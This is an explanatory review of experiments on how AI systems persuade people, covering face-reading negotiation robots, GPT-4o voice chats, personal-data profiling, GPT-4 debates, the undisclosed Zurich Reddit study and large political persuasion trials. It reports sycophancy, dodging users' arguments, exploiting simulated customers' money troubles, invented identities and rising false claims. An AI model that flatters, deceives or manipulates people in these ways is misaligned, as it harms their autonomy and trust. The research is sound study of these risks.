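Later studies have been less encouraging. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, ran two experiments in which people and virtual characters took turns describing photographs. In the first, with 50 people, mimicry slightly increased rapport but had no clear effect on trust. The data were only about three times as likely if mimicry affected rapport as if it didn't, which is weak evidence. For the second experiment, they registered their methods and analysis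 in advance and tested 40 people, enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. Mimicry had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on how often people followed a character's advice in a virtual maze.

None of the characters in these experiments argued for anything, so Hale and Hamilton didn't directly repeat the persuasion test, though the maze advice came closest to it. But if mimicry persuades people by making them like and trust the mimic, as psychologists usually suppose, their result makes the 2005 finding look less secure.

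Mimicry can also go wrong. In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed the copying when the delay was one second, and one of 26 did when it was three seconds. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* reports negative social effects when a mimic moves the same hand as the other person, right for right, instead of mirroring them. Natural-looking behaviour may matter more than exact copying. In *Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Reality*, Aburumman, Gillies and colleagues found that a virtual character's naturalistic nodding had a positive effect.

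### A robot that bargains by reading faces

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the persuasiveness of a system that can use a person's tone or expression with that of an identical system that can't. The closest is the negotiation study by Keskin and colleagues, published in November 2026.

In that study, 66 students at a Turkish university bargained with a small humanoid robot over a shared holiday, including where to go and where to stay. The robot had a target from 0 to 1 for how good a deal it was holding out for. A webcam filmed the student, and software estimated valence and arousal. The robot then added together the changes in valence and arousal since the last reading. A total of zero or more pushed the target up and the robot held firm, while a negative total pushed the target down, towards a concession. Larger changes in expression had larger effects.

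The deadline gradually took over from these reactions:

target = t² × (deadline tactic) + (1 − t²) × (response to the student)

Here t is the share of the ten minutes that has passed, and the response to the student includes their offers as well as their face. That response has a weight of 1 − 0.25, or 75%, halfway through and 19% after nine minutes.

The rule is crude because it simply adds the changes in valence and arousal. If a student gets angry, so that valence falls by 0.2 and arousal rises by 0.5, the total is +0.3 and the robot holds out for more, just as it would if the student were pleased.

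Each student negotiated with the robot twice, once while it used a fixed, general-purpose face reader and once while it used a reader that had adjusted to the student's face during a practice round and kept adjusting. Concessions made up 37.4% of the students' moves with the personalised reader and 28.1% with the fixed one, and the robot's final deal was worth 0.75 instead of 0.73. The value of the students' own deals didn't differ significantly. The students also rated the personalised robot as slightly more convincing and more attentive to their emotions.

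The order of the sessions complicates this result:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised reader first | 38.8% concessions | 22.1% with the fixed reader |
| Fixed reader first | 34.5% concessions | 36.0% with the personalised reader |

Nearly all of the difference comes from students who negotiated with the personalised robot first and then conceded much less in their second session. This drop could be chance, since the effect of order on concessions was not statistically significant. But in the first sessions alone, before anyone had bargained with the other version, the measured gap is about four points, and the true gap could easily be zero.

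It's also unclear whether the personalised reader was more accurate. It learned from the fixed reader's estimates, and nobody checked either against what the students felt. Its arousal scores were higher and more varied, so the robot may have bargained differently for reasons unrelated to reading its opponent more accurately. Most importantly, the study only compares two ways of reading faces, and a robot that ignored faces might have done just as well.

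### Spoken conversations with GPT-4o

A voice system can change opinions without reading tone. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 616 adults in the UK. Participants rated their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far), and most then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model worked in text and a separate program spoke its replies, so the model could respond to what people said but not to how they sounded.

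The researchers told GPT-4o to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views and had no conversation.

| GPT-4o's position | Shift compared with control | Offered new evidence | Engaged with the user's reasons | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
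| Not far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| None given | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% | 98% |
| Too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% | 87% |

The largest shift was 0.96 on this scale, or almost 10 points out of 100. Even with no assigned position, GPT-4o moved people towards "not far enough", which suggests the model leaned that way by default. It also argued that side better. When defending "too far" to people who disagreed, it addressed their reasons in only 24.5% of conversations and often changed the subject. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments for "too far" may be harder to find, or that people may be reluctant to endorse it.

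Sycophancy here means flattering or accommodating users so much that their views go largely unchallenged. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the 452 transcripts for sycophancy and agreed with a human coder on about 92% of judgments in a test sample. Sycophantic conversations didn't shift opinions any more or less than the others. However, only about one conversation in ten was free of sycophancy, so the comparison group was small. The estimate is consistent with an effect of around half a point in either direction, and the researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random.

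Sycophancy made people feel more positive, think the AI agreed with them more and find it more persuasive. But they were poor judges of its influence. On average, they rated the two opinionated versions as similarly persuasive, even though one had shifted opinions two and a half times as far. People who talked to the "too far" version felt less agreement and enjoyed it less than those whose AI had no position, but their ratings didn't reflect how often the AI had dodged their arguments.

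The study covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and it measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. It also had no text-only group, so it is unclear whether speaking aloud added to the effect. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also found that an LLM could persuade people in spoken conversation, but tested this with only 24 people. In both studies, software transcribed participants' speech before the LLM replied.

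### The sound of the system's own voice

In an experiment at the University of Luxembourg, the influence came from the system's voice, and the user's voice was not recorded or analysed. For *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) asked 101 people to make four choices, each between two meals. Of these people, 73 heard one meal in each pair described by an older synthetic voice, built by joining recorded fragments of speech, and the other by a more natural voice generated by a neural network. The remaining 28 heard only the older voice.

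People tended to pick the meal that the natural voice described, a small-to-medium effect. When asked afterwards what had influenced them, they ranked the way the assistant presented the meals last of seven factors, below things like the ingredients and whether they had enjoyed similar dishes before. But they gave it more weight than the control group did, so they may have been partly aware of its influence.

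The natural voices were also faster, at 150 and 180 words a minute compared with 100, and a separate group of listeners had found them easier to understand. People may have preferred the meals described in those voices because they took in the descriptions more easily. Choosing dinner from two suggestions is also a low-stakes decision. *Dark Patterned Voices Manipulate Users*, a news article about the research in Communications of the ACM, warns of the same danger with political candidates and policies, which the experiment didn't test.

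A company could use this effect without knowing anything about its customers, by presenting the option it wants to sell in the nicer voice. But finding that voice may not be simple. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran field experiments with 123,946 automated phone calls and argue in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* that firms need to match the voice to the social context instead of looking for one that people generally prefer.

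Speech may also influence people simply because they have to listen instead of read. Munz writes in *When Voice Guides Our Choice* that people often follow spoken recommendations more readily, but can find it harder to weigh trade-offs by ear. Munz advises designers that it is sometimes better to put the information in writing.

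## Debating bots that knew or guessed personal traits

A text-only chatbot can still learn a good deal about its users from what they type. Someone who mentions the school run, a night shift and their landlord has revealed something about their family, job and housing without being asked. A chatbot could use such facts to choose its arguments. It might defend a higher minimum wage to a tenant by talking about rent, and to a shop owner by talking about customers with more money to spend.

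The evidence that AI can find things out about people is fairly strong, but experiments disagree about how much this helps it persuade them.

### Finding out about a person

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this kind of inference with a guessing game. Across 5,060 conversations, humans and 35 models tried to uncover a personal fact about another player, who might be lying about it. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which summarises two years of research with more than 80,000 participants, lists inference among the abilities AISI has demonstrated in AI models.

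AI systems' accuracy about their users depends on the kind of fact. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what AI systems reported about their users, separating facts from inferences. Among the facts, 93% of outputs about the languages someone used got a high score, compared with 86% for interests, 67% for where the person lived and 45% for who was in their family. The samples were probably small, since the exact figure for family, 45.45%, is what 5 out of 11 gives. Still, the pattern makes sense, because every message shows which language a person writes in, while many conversations never mention a spouse.

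A system with internet access can also learn about a person from outside the conversation. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can search. AI agents matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' family, relationships and location, at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them highly accurate, and their median estimate of the human work each represented was 30 hours. In one case, the agent worked out a home address from the domain name of a family's email. In another, it pieced together the dates of two overlapping relationships, and the volunteer confirmed an affair.

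Paleka and colleagues argue that cost used to protect most people's privacy, because investigating the average person was never worth the money. By the same reasoning, a campaign that could once afford to research only a few donors might now research every voter on its list. The study didn't test whether a dossier would help persuade anyone.

Chatbots can also get people to volunteer the information. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to extract personal data got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it, which is the largest difference, not the typical one. The underlying paper, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, found that the most effective strategies drew on the social side of privacy and kept users' sense of risk low. People who feel they are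 having a friendly chat may not notice how much they disclose.

Models can use what a person discloses without being explicitly told to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service models the goal of promoting a particular option and varied one sentence of the customer's message. Across nine open-source models, the goal increased how often replies exploited the customer's situation, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when the customer said money was extremely tight than when they said it wasn't an issue. The customers were simulated, so the experiment didn't measure whether the changed pitch sold more.

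### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

The best-known experiment on whether personal facts help a chatbot persuade people is a set of online debates that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They recruited 820 adults in the United States and asked for their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Software then matched each person with either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 for a debate.

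It also gave each pair one of 30 propositions and assigned the sides at random. The topics ranged from whether the penny should stay in circulation to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. The researchers had left out questions that needed specialist knowledge or on which nearly everyone agreed. Debaters had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers converted these ratings into agreement with the opponent's side, so a 4 from someone arguing in favour became a 2.

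In two of the four conditions, one debater could also see the opponent's survey answers. GPT-4 had instructions to tailor its arguments to them. Because it didn't have to infer any personal facts, the experiment tests the value of having such facts, not the ability to discover them.

| Opponent | Could see the person's survey answers? | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Human | No | Baseline |
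| Human | Yes | Lower, but not significantly |
| GPT-4 | No | 21.3% higher, but not significantly |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 81.7% higher |

An 81.7% increase in the odds of agreement means a smaller percentage increase in the number of people who agree. Suppose that 30 in 100 people end up agreeing with a human opponent. The odds are 30/70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.7% gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44 people in 100, so GPT-4 with personal data would win over 14 more people in every 100. The estimate is very uncertain. The study's range for the increase runs from 26.3% to 161.4%, which in this example corresponds to 35 to 53 people in 100.

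The final version, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, added another 80 participants and put the increase at 81.2%. It also reported that when GPT-4 with personal data and a human weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The two figures express the same result, because odds of 1.812 to 1 are equivalent to a probability of 64.4%.

The headline figure compares GPT-4 with the data to humans without it, so it combines the effects of using GPT-4 and having the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. That gives an odds ratio of 1.817/1.213, or about 1.5, which in the example above would mean 44 people in 100 instead of 34. By a rough calculation from the working paper's figures, the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a doubling of the odds. This suggests that GPT-4 made good use of six facts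 about a person, but the evidence is much weaker than for the headline result.

Human debaters got no measurable benefit from the same facts. They were paid volunteers who had four minutes to write an opening argument and had to work out what an opponent's age or job implied as they wrote. Professional canvassers might have made better use of the information.

The random assignment of sides is another reason for caution. Someone who had to defend the penny may never have cared about it, and a person without a firm view is easier to persuade. The researchers sorted the topics by how strongly people felt about them, but participants gave their second rating straight after the debate. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object to treating such short-term changes as the whole of persuasion, which can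 also change where people look for information.

Wardle and colleagues also argue that these experiments rarely measure what people think they are talking to, although the same reply may seem like expert advice to one person and a corporate script to another. When they read transcripts from a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories, they found that some participants dismissed it as naive. The debate study did ask people afterwards whether their opponent was human. In the journal version, people who had debated GPT-4 correctly identified it about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought they had debated an AI tended to agree more with their opponent. They may have found it easier to concede to software, or they may have been persuaded first and then concluded from this that their opponent was an AI.

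### Messages written for one kind of reader

Two other studies from 2024 used written messages instead of debates, and they reached different conclusions.

Sandra Matz and colleagues, in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, had ChatGPT write short appeals for different kinds of people. The seven sub-studies involved 1,788 participants and covered subjects including consumer products and climate action. Some messages targeted a personality trait, such as extraversion, and others targeted political ideology or the moral values a person considers most important. To personalise a message, the researchers only had to name or describe the trait in one short prompt. A phone advertisement might talk about parties to an extravert and about a quiet evening to an introvert. Personalised messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones.

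Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, found no such benefit. Microtargeting means aiming a political message at an individual or a small group on the basis of data about them. Hackenburg and Margetts fed people's demographic and political details into GPT-4, which wrote each person a message on a political issue while they waited. The experiment had 8,587 participants, far more than the other two. The microtargeted messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't favour targeting. Changing the type and number of personal details didn't change this pattern.

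| Study | What the model knew | What people received | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six survey answers | A ten-minute debate | Human debaters |
| Matz and colleagues | A trait, ideology or set of moral values | A short message | Messages that didn't fit the reader's profile |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political details | A short message | GPT-4's best general argument |

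The choice of comparison could explain a lot of the disagreement. Suppose a tailored message scores 60 with its intended readers and 50 with everyone else, while a generic message scores 58 with both groups. Comparing the tailored message's scores between the two groups gives a benefit of 10 points, but comparing it with the generic message among its intended readers gives a benefit of only 2. A campaign choosing between tailored and generic messages needs the second figure, because it would not deliberately send people a message tailored to someone else.

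The studies also measured different things. Much of the evidence from Matz and colleagues consists of people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for a policy. A message that fits someone's personality may be pleasant to read without changing their mind, and people can be poor judges of whether they were persuaded, as the spoken conversations about feminism showed.

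Demographic facts may be a weak guide to which argument will persuade someone. Two 40-year-old Conservatives might both oppose a local wind farm, one because of the cost and the other because of the harm to birds. Their age and party don't indicate which objection GPT-4 should answer. Personality could be more useful for a product advertisement, where the choice is mostly about style and few people have a settled view.

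The political subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because matching personality seems to help a little even in politics. Salvi and colleagues describe a third study, by Simchon and colleagues in 2024, in which ChatGPT reworded political advertisements to suit readers' personalities. The tailored versions were slightly more persuasive than the generic ones.

"No personalisation" is a misleading label for a debate because, unlike in a single message, GPT-4 could read and answer its opponent's arguments whether or not it had the survey data. If an opponent of the wind farm typed that turbines kill birds, both versions could reply about birds. The experiment therefore measured what the survey data added to a conversation that was already adapting to the person. It can't show how much that adaptation contributed to persuasion, since no group received GPT-4's arguments without the chance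 to reply.

Hackenburg and Margetts give better evidence on what personal data adds to a political message, because they changed only the data and tested far more people. Their result also fits the largest political experiments, run by AISI with more than 76,000 people, where personalisation had only a small effect. Given the debate result, personal data may still be more useful when the system has several turns to use it.

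### Undisclosed AI on r/changemyview

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change minds on a real forum whose members didn't know about the study.

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a Reddit community of nearly four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, even partly, they award its writer a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change. This gives researchers a public record of who persuaded whom. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI-generated comments.

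The researchers posted more than 1,700 such comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the short summary of their results, describes three versions of the system. The generic version was given only the post it was answering. For the personalised version, a second LLM guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their Reddit history. The third version used a model trained on comments that had won deltas, so that its replies would suit the community.

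The users had not given informed consent or agreed to donate their data, but the instructions for guessing these traits told the model that they had done both, so it needn't worry about ethics or privacy.

Many comments relied on invented identities. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a counsellor who specialised in trauma and abuse, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, so they knew about the false identities when they posted them.

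### The reported success rates

The summary gave these rates of winning a delta:

| Commenter | Success rate |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | About 3% |

The comparison with humans attracted the most attention, but it is the study's least reliable result. The researchers randomly assigned posts among the three versions of the AI, but not between AI and human commenters. The human figure came from ordinary comments on the forum, including quick one-line replies and comments made after the poster had stopped reading, while the AI wrote a full reply every time. For a fair test, the researchers would have had to recruit people to reply to a random share of the same posts with the same effort.

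The analysis also left out more than half of the posts the AI had answered, because they had since disappeared. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unpleasant or unconvincing exchange, the remaining posts would make the AI look more successful than it was.

The bots also used fake identities. Readers may give more weight to a claim about sexual abuse when it seems to come from a survivor, and honest commenters can't choose whichever background would help their case. The success rate therefore reflects both the quality of the arguments and the effect of lying about who was making them. The rate also counts deltas that some people award for a minor point or out of courtesy, and none of the figures measure whether people still held their new view a week later.

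The comparison between the personalised and generic versions is more informative because the assignment was random. Reading someone's posting history, guessing five traits and tailoring the reply added one percentage point. The analysis included only a few hundred posts, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. But nothing here suggests that profiling explains the AI's success, though it was one of the features that most alarmed the forum's members.

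### The argument over consent

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. According to the moderators, the university replied that it had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but that the study had produced important insights, its risks were minimal, and suppressing it would be disproportionate.

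The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. They wrote that members do not come there "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send the university formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish their results. The university said its ethics committee would adopt a stricter review process and consult online communities before studies of this kind.

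That committee had seen the project in advance and warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators also said that the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

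The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, since people who know they are reading AI-written comments may react differently. They also pointed out that everyone on the forum had asked for counterarguments, and said the danger of AI persuasion was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Their defence has some merit, because paid participants assigned to debate the penny are a poor substitute for people discussing something they care about.

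People on r/changemyview ask strangers for counterarguments, but they hadn't agreed to be research subjects, to let a model compile a profile of them, or to read invented stories of abuse. They also couldn't withdraw from the study, because they didn't know about it. Consent was therefore the central complaint, and evidence that the comments did little damage wouldn't have answered it. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the invented identities were a process harm, even if people reached sensible conclusions.

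Other designs were available. Salvi and colleagues obtained consent, anonymised the personal data and told participants afterwards who their opponent had been. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used past threads from the same forum to test how persuasive its models were, without posting anything. In that kind of test, other people rate the AI's replies alongside the human ones. This can show which argument readers find stronger, but not whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

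## Political chatbots compared with static messages and expert humans

The studies of GPT-4 debates and r/changemyview comments varied several things at once, so it is hard to say why the AI was persuasive. Researchers at AISI and several universities have since run experiments large enough to vary one feature of a chatbot at a time. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues.

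Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person. On average, a conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation.

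| Change to the system | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |

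### Conversation against a fixed message

Some participants read a 200-word argument written by GPT-4.5 instead of talking to it. The argument moved them by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points further. The written argument therefore had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, and the difference is good evidence that conversation adds something.

This comparison is weaker evidence that the model was more persuasive because it responded to people. Reading 200 words takes about a minute, while a nine-minute conversation gives a model several chances to introduce new arguments. A closer comparison would have used an article with the same length and facts as the conversation.

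Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about politics in schools, and had GPT-4 argue against each person's position. People received one of four treatments:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to their traits and beliefs
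- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons to change

Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversation did clearly better than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on views about immigration.

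The two results conflict less than they seem to. All the effects in the American study were small, so any gain from conversation would probably have been small too. If conversation had increased the effect of a single message by about half, as it did with GPT-4.5, the gain would have been between 1.3 and 2.1 points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. Their conversations also lasted a few minutes at most, and both topics were so divisive that many people had probably already heard the main arguments.

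The content of the messages may matter more. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize each text in one sentence, and the core arguments were largely the same in every condition. The conversations may therefore have repeated the single message's case. If conversation persuades mainly by making room for more information, these conversations had little to add. This remains a guess, because one-sentence summaries can't show how many facts each version contained.

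In the motivational interviews, GPT-4 worked with what people told it and added no new information. The interviews' poor results suggest that attention to the person is not enough to persuade them.

### Size, training and instructions

Larger models were more persuasive in the Science study, but size mattered less than post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, though the two were probably the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger. The estimated gain from making a model a hundred times bigger was only 3.2 points.

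The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the first, they trained open models, whose internal settings anyone can adjust, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This made no significant difference to persuasion. The second method used a reward model, which is a separate model that scores possible replies. It worked like this:

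1. The chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies to the person's latest message.
2. The reward model read the conversation so far and predicted how far each reply would move the person's opinion. It had learned to do this from 56,283 earlier conversations.
3. The system sent the reply with the highest score.

This is close to the controller in Rosenberg's theory, although it predicts people's reactions instead of measuring them. It raised the open models' effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6. In the study's preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a small version of Meta's Llama went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist who can't afford a frontier model, or can't get past its safeguards, could therefore train a small one.

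Personal information added very little to the models' persuasiveness. The researchers gave some models the person's opening rating and a written explanation of their view. In other versions, they also used nine demographic and political details in training. Averaged across all methods, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. This fits the earlier finding by Hackenburg and Margetts that tailored political messages did no better than generic ones. As in the debates with GPT-4, though, the comparison measures only the value of having personal information before the conversation starts.

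Instructions made a bigger difference. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven named strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Moral reframing (presenting a case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking open questions and listening without judging) did worse than the basic instruction. Both depend on understanding the listener, and a skilled human might do them better than these models did.

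### Claim density and accuracy

To find out why the factual approach worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured each conversation's claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it contained, whether true or false. They counted 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions.

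Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. The average correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies, the plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across every combination of model, training and instructions, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' effect but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points a claim, the extra claims would account for only about a third of a point of that increase. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from comparing strategies and may not apply to those models. Still, it suggests that the reward model also selected better claims or better answers to what the person had just written.

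When the chatbots made more claims, they usually made more false ones too. A model with web access checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The reward model also lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

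The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive options:

| | Average system | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. David Rand, a senior author of the research, told Science News that a chatbot with a quota of facts to fill will eventually run out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). When the researchers told one model to make things up, it didn't become more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it barely tested whether lying helps.

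### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

Changing someone's preferred candidate ought to be harder than changing their view on a policy. Nature published an international study of this, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, on the same day as the Science paper. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned people to chatbots that supported one of the two main candidates in an upcoming election. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

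| Election | Participants | Shift towards a candidate they had opposed |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, 2.3 towards Donald Trump |
| Canadian parliament, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author, gave the American figures in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The effect was roughly four times that of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chatbots made little difference when they supported the candidate a person already preferred.

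One likely reason for the smaller American effects is that almost everyone already had a view of Trump and Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that, in the same project, a chatbot arguing about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs had an effect of more than ten points. Most voters had probably given that question less thought. If chatbots persuade by providing information, they should be most persuasive on the topics people know least about.

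The researchers also tested the role of facts by barring some of the chatbots from using them. The effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. These chatbots could still reply to what people wrote, so responsiveness without facts was not very persuasive. But the ban also made them less responsive, because a chatbot that can't use facts can't properly answer a voter who asks, for example, what a candidate did about hospital waiting times.

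It is less clear how many votes this would change. Rand said the effects were enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Lisa Argyle, who was not involved in the research, told Science News that the American chatbots changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own candidate. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a 100-point scale will still vote the same way, but the same shift matters more in someone who starts at 48.

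In all three countries, chatbots that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, although all the chatbots were told to stick to facts. Czarnek suggests that the models reproduce a pattern found online, where right-leaning Americans are more likely to share misleading content.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

A 200-word message or an advertisement is a fairly weak comparison for a chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to persuade. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations. The first three covered ten British policy questions. The people being persuaded didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

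The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. Another group was made up of the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The best performer in each expert group won £1,000.

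| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved opinions by about 13 points. They were more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues, and no individual human was reliably better. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders.

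To help the debaters catch up, the researchers then gave 43 of them a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours of coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be chance.

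In the same experiment, the researchers made some of the AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | How far it trailed full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

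The debaters' gap is 6.0 points here and 4.6 in the earlier table because this analysis compares them only with the AI systems in their own experiment. Slowing the AI reduced its estimated lead over the coached debaters to zero, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

This is the clearest evidence so far of where the AI's advantage comes from. The slowed systems used the same models and could still read everything the other person typed. If they had a superhuman ability to understand people, it wasn't enough to beat a well-prepared human writing at the same rate.

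The text format may also exaggerate the AI's advantage. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. They couldn't paste in prepared passages or type while they waited for a reply. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so a debater could make many more points aloud. An AI would need about two minutes to say what it had written in under a second. The study didn't test spoken conversations or persuasion between people who already know and trust each other.

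### What slowing the AI changed

Full-speed AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and slowed AI made about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this explains most of the difference in persuasive effect. Across 13 groups of humans and AI systems, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After they allowed for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

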